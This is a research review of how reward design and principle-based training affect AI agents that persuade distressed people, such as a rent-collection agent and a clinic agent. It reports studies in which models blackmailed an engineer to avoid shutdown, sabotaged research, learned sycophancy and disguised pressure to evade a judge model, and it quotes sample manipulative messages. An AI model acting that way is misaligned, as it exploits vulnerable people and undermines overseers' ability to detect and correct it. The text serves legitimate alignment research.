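| Case | Gain | Detection rate | Break-even penalty | Change in reward with a penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, weak judge | 0.20 | 50% | 0.44 | +0.065 |
| Guilt, better judge | 0.20 | 80% | 0.27 | −0.025 |
| Frightening a tenant who is already panicking | 0.30 | 80% | 0.40 | +0.075 |
| A veiled reproach | 0.15 | 30% | 0.60 | +0.075 |

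In the earlier examples, one tenant in ten panics, and the frightening message makes that tenant 30 percentage points more likely to sign. A penalty just large enough to offset an average gain of 0.20 is too small to offset the gain from frightening her. In the earlier calculation, an agent that could recognise panicking tenants was frightening half of them after 98 updates. With this penalty, it would take about 390 updates to reach that point, so the penalty delays the exploitation of the most vulnerable people but doesn't prevent it.

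A veiled reproach persuades fewer people than an open guilt trip, but the judge usually misses it. With a penalty of 0.3, an agent earns more reward by hinting that the tenant should think of her children than by saying outright that a good mother would sign, so training would push it towards hinting.

A larger penalty would deal with both cases, but the agent would also lose more reward whenever the judge wrongly flags a message. Suppose the judge mistakes the sentence about court for a threat in 40% of conversations, and flags 5% of messages that don't mention court. Telling the tenant about the hearing would then increase the agent's average penalty by 0.105 if each flag carries a penalty of 0.3, and by 0.21 if each carries 0.6. If she is at least as likely to sign without that information, the agent will learn to leave it out. A developer should therefore check which honest messages the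 judge flags before increasing a penalty.

The gain is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The developer could tell the agent to use the tactic in a random half of its simulated conversations, but the result would be an average over simulated people, some of whom are much easier to exploit than others.

### A limit instead of a price

If the penalty is fixed, an agent will still use the tactic whenever doing so adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. The developer could instead set a limit, for example that the judge may flag at most 2% of conversations, and adjust the penalty during training to enforce it. This is called *constrained reinforcement learning*.

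Dai and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies determine the reward.) They used one model to score how helpful a reply is, which gives the reward, and another to score how harmful it is, which gives the cost. Training then looks for the highest average reward with an average cost no higher than a limit L. It does this by maximising:

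reward − λ · (cost − L)

Unlike a fixed penalty, λ rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this happening in a short training run. It also shows that loosening the limit makes a model more helpful but less harmless, so the developer still has to trade one off against the other.

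The advantage of a limit, *Position* (2025) argues, is that it states the result the developer wants, whereas a penalty of 0.3 has no meaning on its own because it only sets the weight of one quantity against another. A badly chosen penalty can also do a lot of damage. In an experiment with a simulated robot, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that a penalty of 1 led to massive violations, while a penalty of 5 produced a robot that never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the penalty has to be larger in tasks where the agent can earn more. It also warns that a large penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid violations and ignore its task. For example, a model trained this way to collect overdue rent might send every tenant a polite greeting and never mention the debt.

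Sometimes no fixed penalty makes an agent choose the best permitted action. *Vulcan* (2018) describes a choice between three actions: a cautious one, a riskier one that earns more and stays within the limit, and one that earns the most but breaks the limit. The agent picks the forbidden action with any penalty below 125 and the cautious one with any penalty above 125. Still, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a method that uses a fixed penalty.

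Wei and colleagues define their problem as finding the largest change in belief that a prosecutor can achieve while staying above a set level of good conduct. But they train with a fixed penalty instead of enforcing that limit, so their results don't show whether a limit would have worked better.

A limit doesn't solve the problem of judges' mistakes. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a perfectly honest agent will exceed a limit of 2%, so the penalty will keep rising and the agent will learn to avoid whatever sets off false alarms. To allow a true rate of 2% when the judge detects 80% of cases, the developer should set the limit at 6.5% of conversations flagged. But if the agent learns to disguise its pressure until the judge catches only 30% of it, the true rate could rise to 6% while the flagged rate stays at 6.5%.

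An average limit can also be unfair to vulnerable people. Suppose the limit allows pressure in 2% of conversations and 2% of tenants are easy to exploit. The agent gets the most reward by pressuring those tenants, so it could pressure every one of them and still comply. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with stricter conditions. One requires high confidence that the model is safe, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm. Constraining the whole distribution should make rare, severe cases harder to hide, but only if the cost model rates them as severe.

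### Penalising false beliefs

A judge that looks for forbidden tactics can miss a misleading message in which every sentence is true. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether a conversation left the listener with less accurate beliefs about the facts, which they call *belief misalignment*. A language model estimates how strongly the listener believes each fact before and after the conversation. The score is the increase in total error divided by the number of messages the speaker sent.

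In one of their tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. Suppose the house is small and noisy, with a garage and a basement but no garden. The buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of five features, so the total error is 2.5. After four messages from the seller, the buyer's belief is 0.9 that the house is big, 0.9 that it is quiet and 0.9 that it has a garage. The error is now 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9. It has risen by 0.4 over four messages, so the score is 0.4 / 4, or 0.1. When 20 people rated 60 conversations for deception, their ratings correlated more strongly with this measure (0.79) than with a count of false statements (0.61).

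Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B as the seller. The table gives some of their results, with the deception score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO and PPO are training algorithms.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
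| KTO, rewarded for low deception only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, rewarded for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result, a 77.6% reduction in deception from 0.49 to 0.11, comes from a seller whose reward didn't depend on getting the buyer to view the house. It shows that a model can learn to be more honest when it has nothing to gain by lying. The seller with both goals is a better comparison for the landlord's agent, and its deception score fell by about 41%, to 0.29.

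Abdulhai and colleagues write that the PPO seller became more honest "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but its task reward was about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Something about the reinforcement learning other than honesty may have caused this, because the seller rewarded only for the task did just as badly. Imitating filtered conversations cut deception to 0.25 without lowering task reward, but nobody then trained that seller for results, and in the Old Bailey experiment such training wore away the good effects of clean examples.

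A penalty on false beliefs would apply to the frightening message, and it might apply to an agent that talked the tenant out of believing she could contest the claim. It would not apply to the blaming message, because that message doesn't make her beliefs about the debt, the date or the plan any less accurate.

### Rewarding empathy

Other researchers have tried rewarding good conduct instead of penalising bad. In *Empathetic Persuasion*, Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children, using 1,017 conversations between people. The reward was a weighted sum, with 0.55 for emotion, 0.25 for persuasion strategy, and 0.1 each for consistency and avoiding repetition.

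The emotion reward measures imitation more than empathy. A classifier labels each message with one of 23 emotions, and the reward is highest when the model's message has the same label as the human fundraiser's at that point. If p is the probability the classifier gives to the matching emotion, the reward is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. A label describes the emotion in a message, which may not be the emotion it causes. But the labels include "guilty" and "afraid", so if a fundraiser tried to make someone feel guilty, the model could be rewarded for doing the same. The classifier was also right only 58% of the time.

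*PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022) added a reward for matching the fundraiser's politeness, and a second model that rewrote unsympathetic messages. Neither system loses any reward for applying pressure. A message can be warm and polite and still exploit someone's distress, as in "I can hear how worried you are about your children, and signing tonight would be such a loving thing to do."

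The two papers report donation rates of 68% and 67%, compared with 61% and 50% for two older systems. These comparisons are weak because at least one paper must have compared ratings from different groups of people. In the first study, 20 people talked to the model, and in the second, three experts rated 40 conversations, yet both papers give exactly the same scores for the older systems.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new scoring criteria for each turn of a conversation, based on what the person needs at that point. Early in a distressing conversation, the criteria favor acknowledging the person's feelings. Later they favor helping the person understand the problem, and then helping them decide what to do. Under criteria like these, an agent that answered the tenant's 2 a.m. message with a request to sign would score badly. But the method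 is for emotional support, where the agent has nothing to sell. If a reward for signatures were added, the agent could use the same skill to judge when she was ready to give in.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) looks at what happens after someone agrees to donate. Its reward combines the person's intention to donate, the donation itself and a term for changes of mind. Including the last term reduced the number of simulated donors who took back their agreement. These donors may have had better reasons to give, or the agent may have made it harder for them to back out, and counting retractions doesn't distinguish between the two.

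## Can training reward the effect on the person instead of policing the words?

A penalty on tactics works only if a judge recognises pressure however the agent words it. A developer could instead measure how anxious the person is after the conversation, whether her wishes have changed, or whether she regrets her decision a month later. Training would then penalise a veiled reproach as heavily as an open one if it hurt her as much. But the developer has to decide which effects count as bad, and distress alone is a poor guide to that.

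### A worrying scan

Suppose a scan has found a small spot on a man's lung, and one in 20 such spots turns out to be cancer. The clinic's agent has to persuade him to book a second scan in three months. It could send one of three messages:

- **Plain facts.** The message describes the spot and gives the odds. His anxiety rises to 4 out of 10.
- **Exaggeration.** The message says he probably has cancer. His anxiety rises to 7.
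- **False reassurance.** The message says the scan was clear and the clinic just needs another picture for its records. His anxiety is 1.

Suppose also that 75% of patients book after the exaggeration and 60% after either of the other messages. The table gives the average reward if we subtract 0.1 for each penalised point of anxiety and 0.3 for a false claim.

| Message | Bookings only | Penalty on all anxiety | Penalty on anxiety above 4 | Penalties on anxiety above 4 and false claims |
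|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exaggeration | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| False reassurance | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Penalising all anxiety makes the false reassurance the best message by far. Penalising only the anxiety that the plain facts wouldn't have caused deals with the exaggeration, but the lie still scores as well as the truth. The plain message wins only when honesty has its own term:

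r = b − 0.1 · max(0, A − 4) − 0.3 · F

Here b is the booking rate, A is the patient's anxiety, and F is 1 if the message makes a false claim and 0 otherwise.

A developer might try to replace the honesty term with a penalty for any departure from 4, up or down. That would catch this lie. But it would also penalise an agent that honestly lowered the man's anxiety to 3 by offering to answer his questions, and it would miss a lie about the price of the scan that left his anxiety unchanged.

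The distress term is still worth having, because it covers cases that honesty checks miss, such as the blaming message to the tenant.

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty of the same form but doesn't test it. The penalty starts when the emotional tone of a reply is too similar to the user's. It compares two texts and doesn't measure the effect on the user, so a soothing lie to a frightened patient would probably go unpenalized.

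### Rewarding how people feel

Some researchers have already trained models using simulated emotional reactions as the reward. *RLVER* (2025), by Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, used simulated users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator estimates how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

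This training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o's 79.9. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so part of the gain may come from learning what that simulator responds well to. The model's score on everyday conversation rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

A reward for good mood resembles the penalty on all anxiety, which favoured the lie about the scan, but it doesn't always favour agreement. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) gives an example in which an RLVER model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict, and the emotion score fell to 10. A rival model identified the user's wish for recognition of their creative work, and its score reached 98. This is a single conversation, chosen to show the rival model's strengths.

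Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a much more systematic test in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They noticed that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They retrained the model, varying the share of these users from none to half, and then showed each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

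The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. Across the runs with at least 24.6% validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points even for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for those who made no request. The models could still tell at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but they had become more likely to side with both.

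Replacing the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the rater could see how pleased the user was. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising endorsement, but they don't recommend it because the results varied so much between training runs. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) similarly found that training on an empathy reward improved empathy without correcting sycophancy. These results are reasons to reward honesty separately.

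### Penalising changes in what people want

Another approach is to measure whether the system has changed the person's preferences, rather than their mood. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied software that chooses what people see online. A system that learns to maximise long-term engagement can increase it by making users' tastes easier to satisfy.

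They scored each recommended item three times:

engagement with current preferences + ν₁ · engagement with initial preferences + ν₂ · engagement with "natural" preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count. Natural preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Suppose a recommender turns a keen gardener into a gambler. Betting videos would score well on his current preferences, but badly on his original and natural ones.

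In a simulation, the ordinary system scored 7.49 on current engagement, −0.08 on users' initial preferences and −1.09 on their natural preferences. With the extra terms, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30%, but users got content they would also have liked at the start. The simulation involved no real users, and the researchers designed it so that changing people's tastes would be rewarded.

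This method would reward the landlord's agent based on whether the tenant would have wanted the plan before the agent wrote to her. That would discourage the frightening message, but it could also discourage honest persuasion, which often works by changing what people want. For example, a man who has avoided doctors for years may want a second scan once he knows the odds, but that would count as a loss when judged by his initial preferences. Natural preferences are also hard to apply here, because a random message isn't neutral. The nearest equivalent is what the person would have wanted after reading the plain facts.

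### No credit for results obtained through fear

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalise changes in the person at all. They remove the agent's reason to cause them. They start by marking part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. The agent then gets no credit for results that it reaches by changing the delicate part:

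ordinary score = U(a, Z under a)
path-specific score = U(a, Z under ā)

Here U is the total reward, a is the action the agent is considering, ā is a default action, and Z is the delicate part.

In the paper's illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

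For the scan, the delicate part could be the patient's anxiety and the default could be the plain message. The developer would estimate how many patients would book if they read the exaggeration but felt only as anxious as the plain message would make them. If anxiety accounted for the exaggeration's whole advantage, its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. But some patients may book because the exaggeration led them to believe they probably have cancer, and the agent would still get credit for that. If the developer marked all beliefs as delicate, the agent would get no credit for informing anyone, so the developer would have to separate true beliefs from false ones, which again requires a check on honesty.

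Nobody can observe a patient who has read the exaggerated message but feels as he would have felt after reading the plain one. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish these scores, although a simulation can calculate them.

The method also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting distress that already exists. If the person on the path falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, an agent trained this way would have no reason to frighten the tenant, but if she was already panicking, it could still gain by telling her that signing would make the panic stop. Removing the incentive doesn't remove every effect, either. In a test with simulated recommendations, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

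### Feedback after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. An agent can therefore earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome instead. The difference lies in where the expected benefit U comes from:

foresight value = average U, given what the customer believes after the chat
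hindsight value = average U, given what a separate simulation predicts

The chatbot can influence the customer's beliefs, but its sales talk doesn't enter the simulation of what happens next. Even if that simulation contains mistakes, the chatbot can't gain by making them worse.

In a study, 200 people had to find a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase had the feature, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to return the product. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

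| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. This is the best evidence from real people for any of these designs. But few personal decisions are as easy to check as whether a television has 8K resolution. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so their second ratings couldn't show whether the chatbot had put them off a good product.

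Ratings based on medical outcomes can also reward false reassurance. Suppose patients learn only whether the spot was cancer. They rate the false reassurance 5 if the spot was harmless and 1 if it wasn't, and they rate the plain message 4 either way. Since 19 spots in 20 are harmless, the false reassurance averages 4.8, so training would favor it. To correct this, the developer would have to show patients the original scan report as well, so that they could judge the agent on what it knew and not only on the outcome.

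### Would they approve later?

People could say later whether they approve of how the agent influenced them, instead of rating the result. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes this reflective endorsement among its conditions for acceptable influence. It is appealing because the tenant is better placed than a judge model to say whether the agent treated her fairly.

An AI's influence can also change the preferences a person uses to judge that influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the assistant, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the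 start. Relying on a person's initial preferences isn't safe either, because a therapy chatbot might then reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would have come to question. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would often keep the AI from acting.

People may also approve of a bad method because they are grateful for the result. If the exaggerated message leads a man to book a scan that finds an early cancer, he may be glad the agent frightened him. Training on his approval would reward the agent for telling the next 19 patients that they probably have cancer too.

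Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose asking users who opt in, days or weeks after a conversation, about regret and progress towards their goals. They point out that discomfort can serve people's long-term interests, as when a mentor criticises a bad plan. If a user reports regret a month later, it is hard to tell which of 50 messages caused it, so they suggest training another model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. That would provide earlier feedback, but the AI being trained could then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

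*Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for identifying regret in real conversations with AI systems. A remark such as "I'm so stupid" counts only if the user links the regret to something they did under the AI's influence. This rule avoids blaming the AI for every bad decision, but it misses people who never realise that the AI influenced them.

### Measuring distress without exploiting it

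Simulated users make distress look easier to measure than it is. *EIBench* (2026) gives its simulated user explicit scores for anger and trust, but a real tenant ashamed of her debt may write only, "Fine, where do I sign?" A detector that reads her text would detect no distress. An agent might also learn to ask for one-word answers, which show fewer signs of distress.

Training on emotion also doesn't necessarily make a model better at reading it. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested an RLVER model with difficult simulated users, including some who escalated or demanded validation. It was much better than the untrained model at improving the users' mood (0.963 against 0.761), but not measurably better at tracking how they felt.

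Even when the effect on the person is measured well, the wrong baseline can reward lying. Suppose another patient's father died of lung cancer, and the plain facts alone raise the patient's anxiety to 8. With the threshold still at 4, the plain message gets a reward of 0.20. The false reassurance gets 0.30, even after the penalty for lying, so the agent learns to lie to the most frightened patients. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) avoids a fixed threshold by comparing each reply with others the model could have given. It scores the simulated user's next emotion as +1, 0 or −1. But if true and exaggerated news both cause a negative emotion, they get the same score, and a comforting lie scores higher than either.

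A fairer baseline would be this man's likely reaction to the plain facts. To estimate it, the clinic would need to know about his father, and a letting agency would need to know what frightens each tenant. Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring wellbeing creates privacy risks and recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent. But voluntary follow-ups introduce bias, because a tenant who has lost her home may be the least likely to reply.

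Information about distress can also help an agent choose whom to exploit. When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training which users wanted validation, it learned to endorse those users at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. Liu and colleagues used readings of a simulated listener's state to make their agent more persuasive, and a landlord could use readings of fear the same way.

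A developer can reduce this risk by using the detector only to score training conversations and never showing its readings to the agent. But to avoid distressing people, the agent still has to learn what distresses them. If the landlord later retrained the agent to maximise signatures, it would already have that knowledge.

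## Do written principles and good examples hold up when a model is pushed to succeed?

Penalties and rewards teach a model which messages score well, but they don't teach it why. Developers also train models on written principles for how to treat people, hoping they will behave well in situations that no reward covered. Ideally, the landlord's agent would not mention the tenant's children even if doing so got more signatures.

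### What the developers' rules allow

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lets Claude appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it prohibits exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing a person's reasoning. These rules come close to banning affective exploitation. They allow the plain message to the tenant, because the court date is real and bears on her decision. They rule out the frightening message because it is inaccurate and the blaming message because it is irrelevant.

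The 2 a.m. message is again harder to judge because everything in it is accurate and relevant. The objection has to be that the agent exploited her panic. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An agent that hid its reason for waiting would fail this useful check. But an agent could disclose its reason and still benefit from her panic, which was also the problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence.

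OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. It forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda, for example by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. The landlord's agent is pursuing the landlord's agenda, so this rule may not apply. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. An agent that tailors guilt to one tenant is arguably targeted, and one that writes to 10,000 tenants operates at scale. But the promise appears alongside others about persecution and mass surveillance, so OpenAI may have had much larger harms in mind. Some further commitments, such as easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products, so they would not cover a letting agency's agent even if it ran on an OpenAI model.

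The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. It sets a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Making one tenant feel guilty falls far below that threshold, so the framework doesn't help in choosing between the plain message and the blaming one.

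Anthropic generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It sees a stronger case for firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgement may not be reliable, or where flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

The last two conditions seem to fit an agent with a sales target. A landlord could fill the agent's instructions with reasons why the tenant would be better off signing, and a model that judges each case on its merits would have to consider them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval produced kind reasons for telling a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. A flat ban on offering relief from distress as a reason to sign would sometimes be clumsy, but it would leave less room for this kind of reasoning.

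### From a document to a habit

A developer can have a judge model grade replies against the written principles. If the grades become part of the reward, they have all the problems of a tactic penalty.

Another method is to have a model criticise and rewrite replies, then train the agent to imitate the rewritten versions. Suppose the first draft reads, "I know this is hard, but think what signing would mean for your children." A reviewing model, given the rule about relevant emotions, might write that concern for her children is no reason to prefer this plan to a longer one. It would then rewrite the reply as a question about what she can afford.

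The developer can also train the model on documents about the principles, such as articles and short stories, using the same method as for its original training text. In one story, an AI rent collector might read in a tenant's file that she dreads being thought a bad mother. The story can include the collector's thoughts, so it can show why the collector decides not to use that fear.

### Teaching Claude why

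*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods at Anthropic. In earlier tests, models playing company agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged across the three scenarios.

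| Additional training | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI passing up similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% or less |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, given that every example showed good behaviour in a situation much like the test. To get better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its replies, such as to be honest or to leave important decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. The new replies were more likely to explain why the misconduct would be wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the opportunity for it.

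In the advice examples, the user, not the AI, is tempted to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. An equivalent for persuasion might be a fundraiser who asks whether to tell a hesitant donor that a child will die without her $30. The advice set worked at least as well as the larger set of temptation examples, though it contained only about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million. Most of the benefit depended on the last step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply.

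Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures measure only blackmail and come from models trained differently, so they can't be compared with those in the table. Many of the stories, none of which were about blackmail, described ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed a character setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

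Training on situations similar to the test lowered the misconduct rate in the three scenarios but did not improve results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice examples gave better audit results, though they resembled the test much less.

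This applies to emotional pressure. A developer could train the landlord's agent on thousands of conversations in which it declines to mention a tenant's children. The agent might then pass a test about children but still tell an elderly tenant that his late wife would be ashamed of him.

### An agent by another name

In the research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about fictional AIs. Businesses often give their agents other names. If the effect carries over to persuasion, a rent-collection agent called "Riley" might use more pressure than the same model called "Claude", and a developer who tested it only as "Claude" would miss the difference.

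Training on documents didn't entirely remove this separation between the model and the character. Trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and a gap remained even in Opus 4.5. But models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it.

### Instructions to succeed and rewards for success

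The three scenarios put a model under pressure because its instructions give it a strong goal. In one variant of the training, the researchers went further by telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, then training it on well-behaved replies. This reduced misconduct more than training without that instruction. A developer could do the same for the landlord's agent by pairing "Get the signature whatever it takes" with a reply that tells the tenant about the court hearing and asks what she can afford.

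Rewarding a model for signatures is a different kind of pressure, because it changes the model itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents and good examples, then continued with reinforcement learning, and the benefits lasted. But they chose tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour and gave no reward for misconduct. The experiment therefore shows that the benefits can survive more training, but not that they can survive training that rewards the model for pressuring people.

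The Old Bailey experiment is closer to that case, and the benefits of clean examples largely wore off there under an outcome reward. Those prosecutors were small models that had imitated honest arguments without studying the reasons for honesty, so the benefits might last longer in a model taught the way Claude was. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that they would. They write that their methods wouldn't reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit a badly designed reward, and that developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

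Good principles may only delay an agent's use of pressure. In the earlier example of a reward for signatures, an agent that started out better behaved took longer to adopt pressure but still adopted it. The same would happen here if principles changed only how the agent behaves at first and not how it responds to the reward. If a model that understands why pressure is wrong also learns to use it more slowly, the delay could be much longer.

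### Would it carry over to guilt and fear?

Kutasov and colleagues didn't test appeals to guilt or fear. The closest of their three scenarios is blackmail, which works through the victim's fear. But blackmail is coercion, and a model can easily recognise it as wrong. After the advice training, one model called using the engineer's affair against him "manipulative and unethical". An appeal to guilt or fear, such as a remark about being a good parent, is much easier to mistake for kindness.

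Other researchers at Anthropic are less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a team leader's account of research priorities, not an experiment on persuasion, so it isn't evidence about guilt or fear either. It is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which tested many sets of examples and highlighted those that worked best, because most attempts could generalise poorly even if a few do well.

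Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. This matters for any method that teaches a model reasons, because developers can't be sure that the reasons it writes down are the ones it acted on. The landlord's agent might write that it left out the children because they were irrelevant, when it may have left them out because it suspected a test. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative.

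The evidence is somewhat more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

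The agents needed benchmarks to judge whether a method had worked, but emotional pressure is harder to measure than a wrong answer. An automated researcher with a poor test of guilt appeals could quickly find a method that improves the score without reducing the model's veiled reproaches.

### A warmer agent

In the debt-collection study, models often seemed coercive because they stressed legal consequences and ignored the debtor's distress. Making an agent warmer might soften such messages, but it can also make the agent less willing to correct someone.

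*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) describes retraining five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The retrained models were about 40% more likely to reinforce a user's false belief, and the effect was greatest when the user expressed sadness. This is a relative increase, so a model that had reinforced 10 false beliefs in 100 would now reinforce about 14. The warm models also gave more incorrect answers, including problematic medical advice. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, one replied that it can sometimes provide relief.

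Suppose the tenant writes, "I've failed my children, and if I don't sign tonight we'll be on the street this weekend." She is both sad and mistaken about the deadline, the combination that caused the most trouble. A warm agent might tell her that signing would be a brave step. It would then be letting her act on a false deadline, even though it didn't invent it.

Standard tests probably would not have shown the change. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on two general benchmarks and refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also trained some models to be colder, and those stayed as accurate as before or improved, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the errors.

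*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes that empathy itself makes models less factual and reliable. Its experiments compare warm training data with data that has no added tone and with data whose warmth adapts to the situation. They also vary the model's instructions. Some ask for different levels of warmth, from minimal to extreme, while others put accuracy first, add an explicit warning against sycophancy, or ask for warmth only about feelings and directness about facts. Under that last instruction, the landlord's agent could acknowledge that the tenant is frightened and then tell her plainly that nobody can evict her this weekend.

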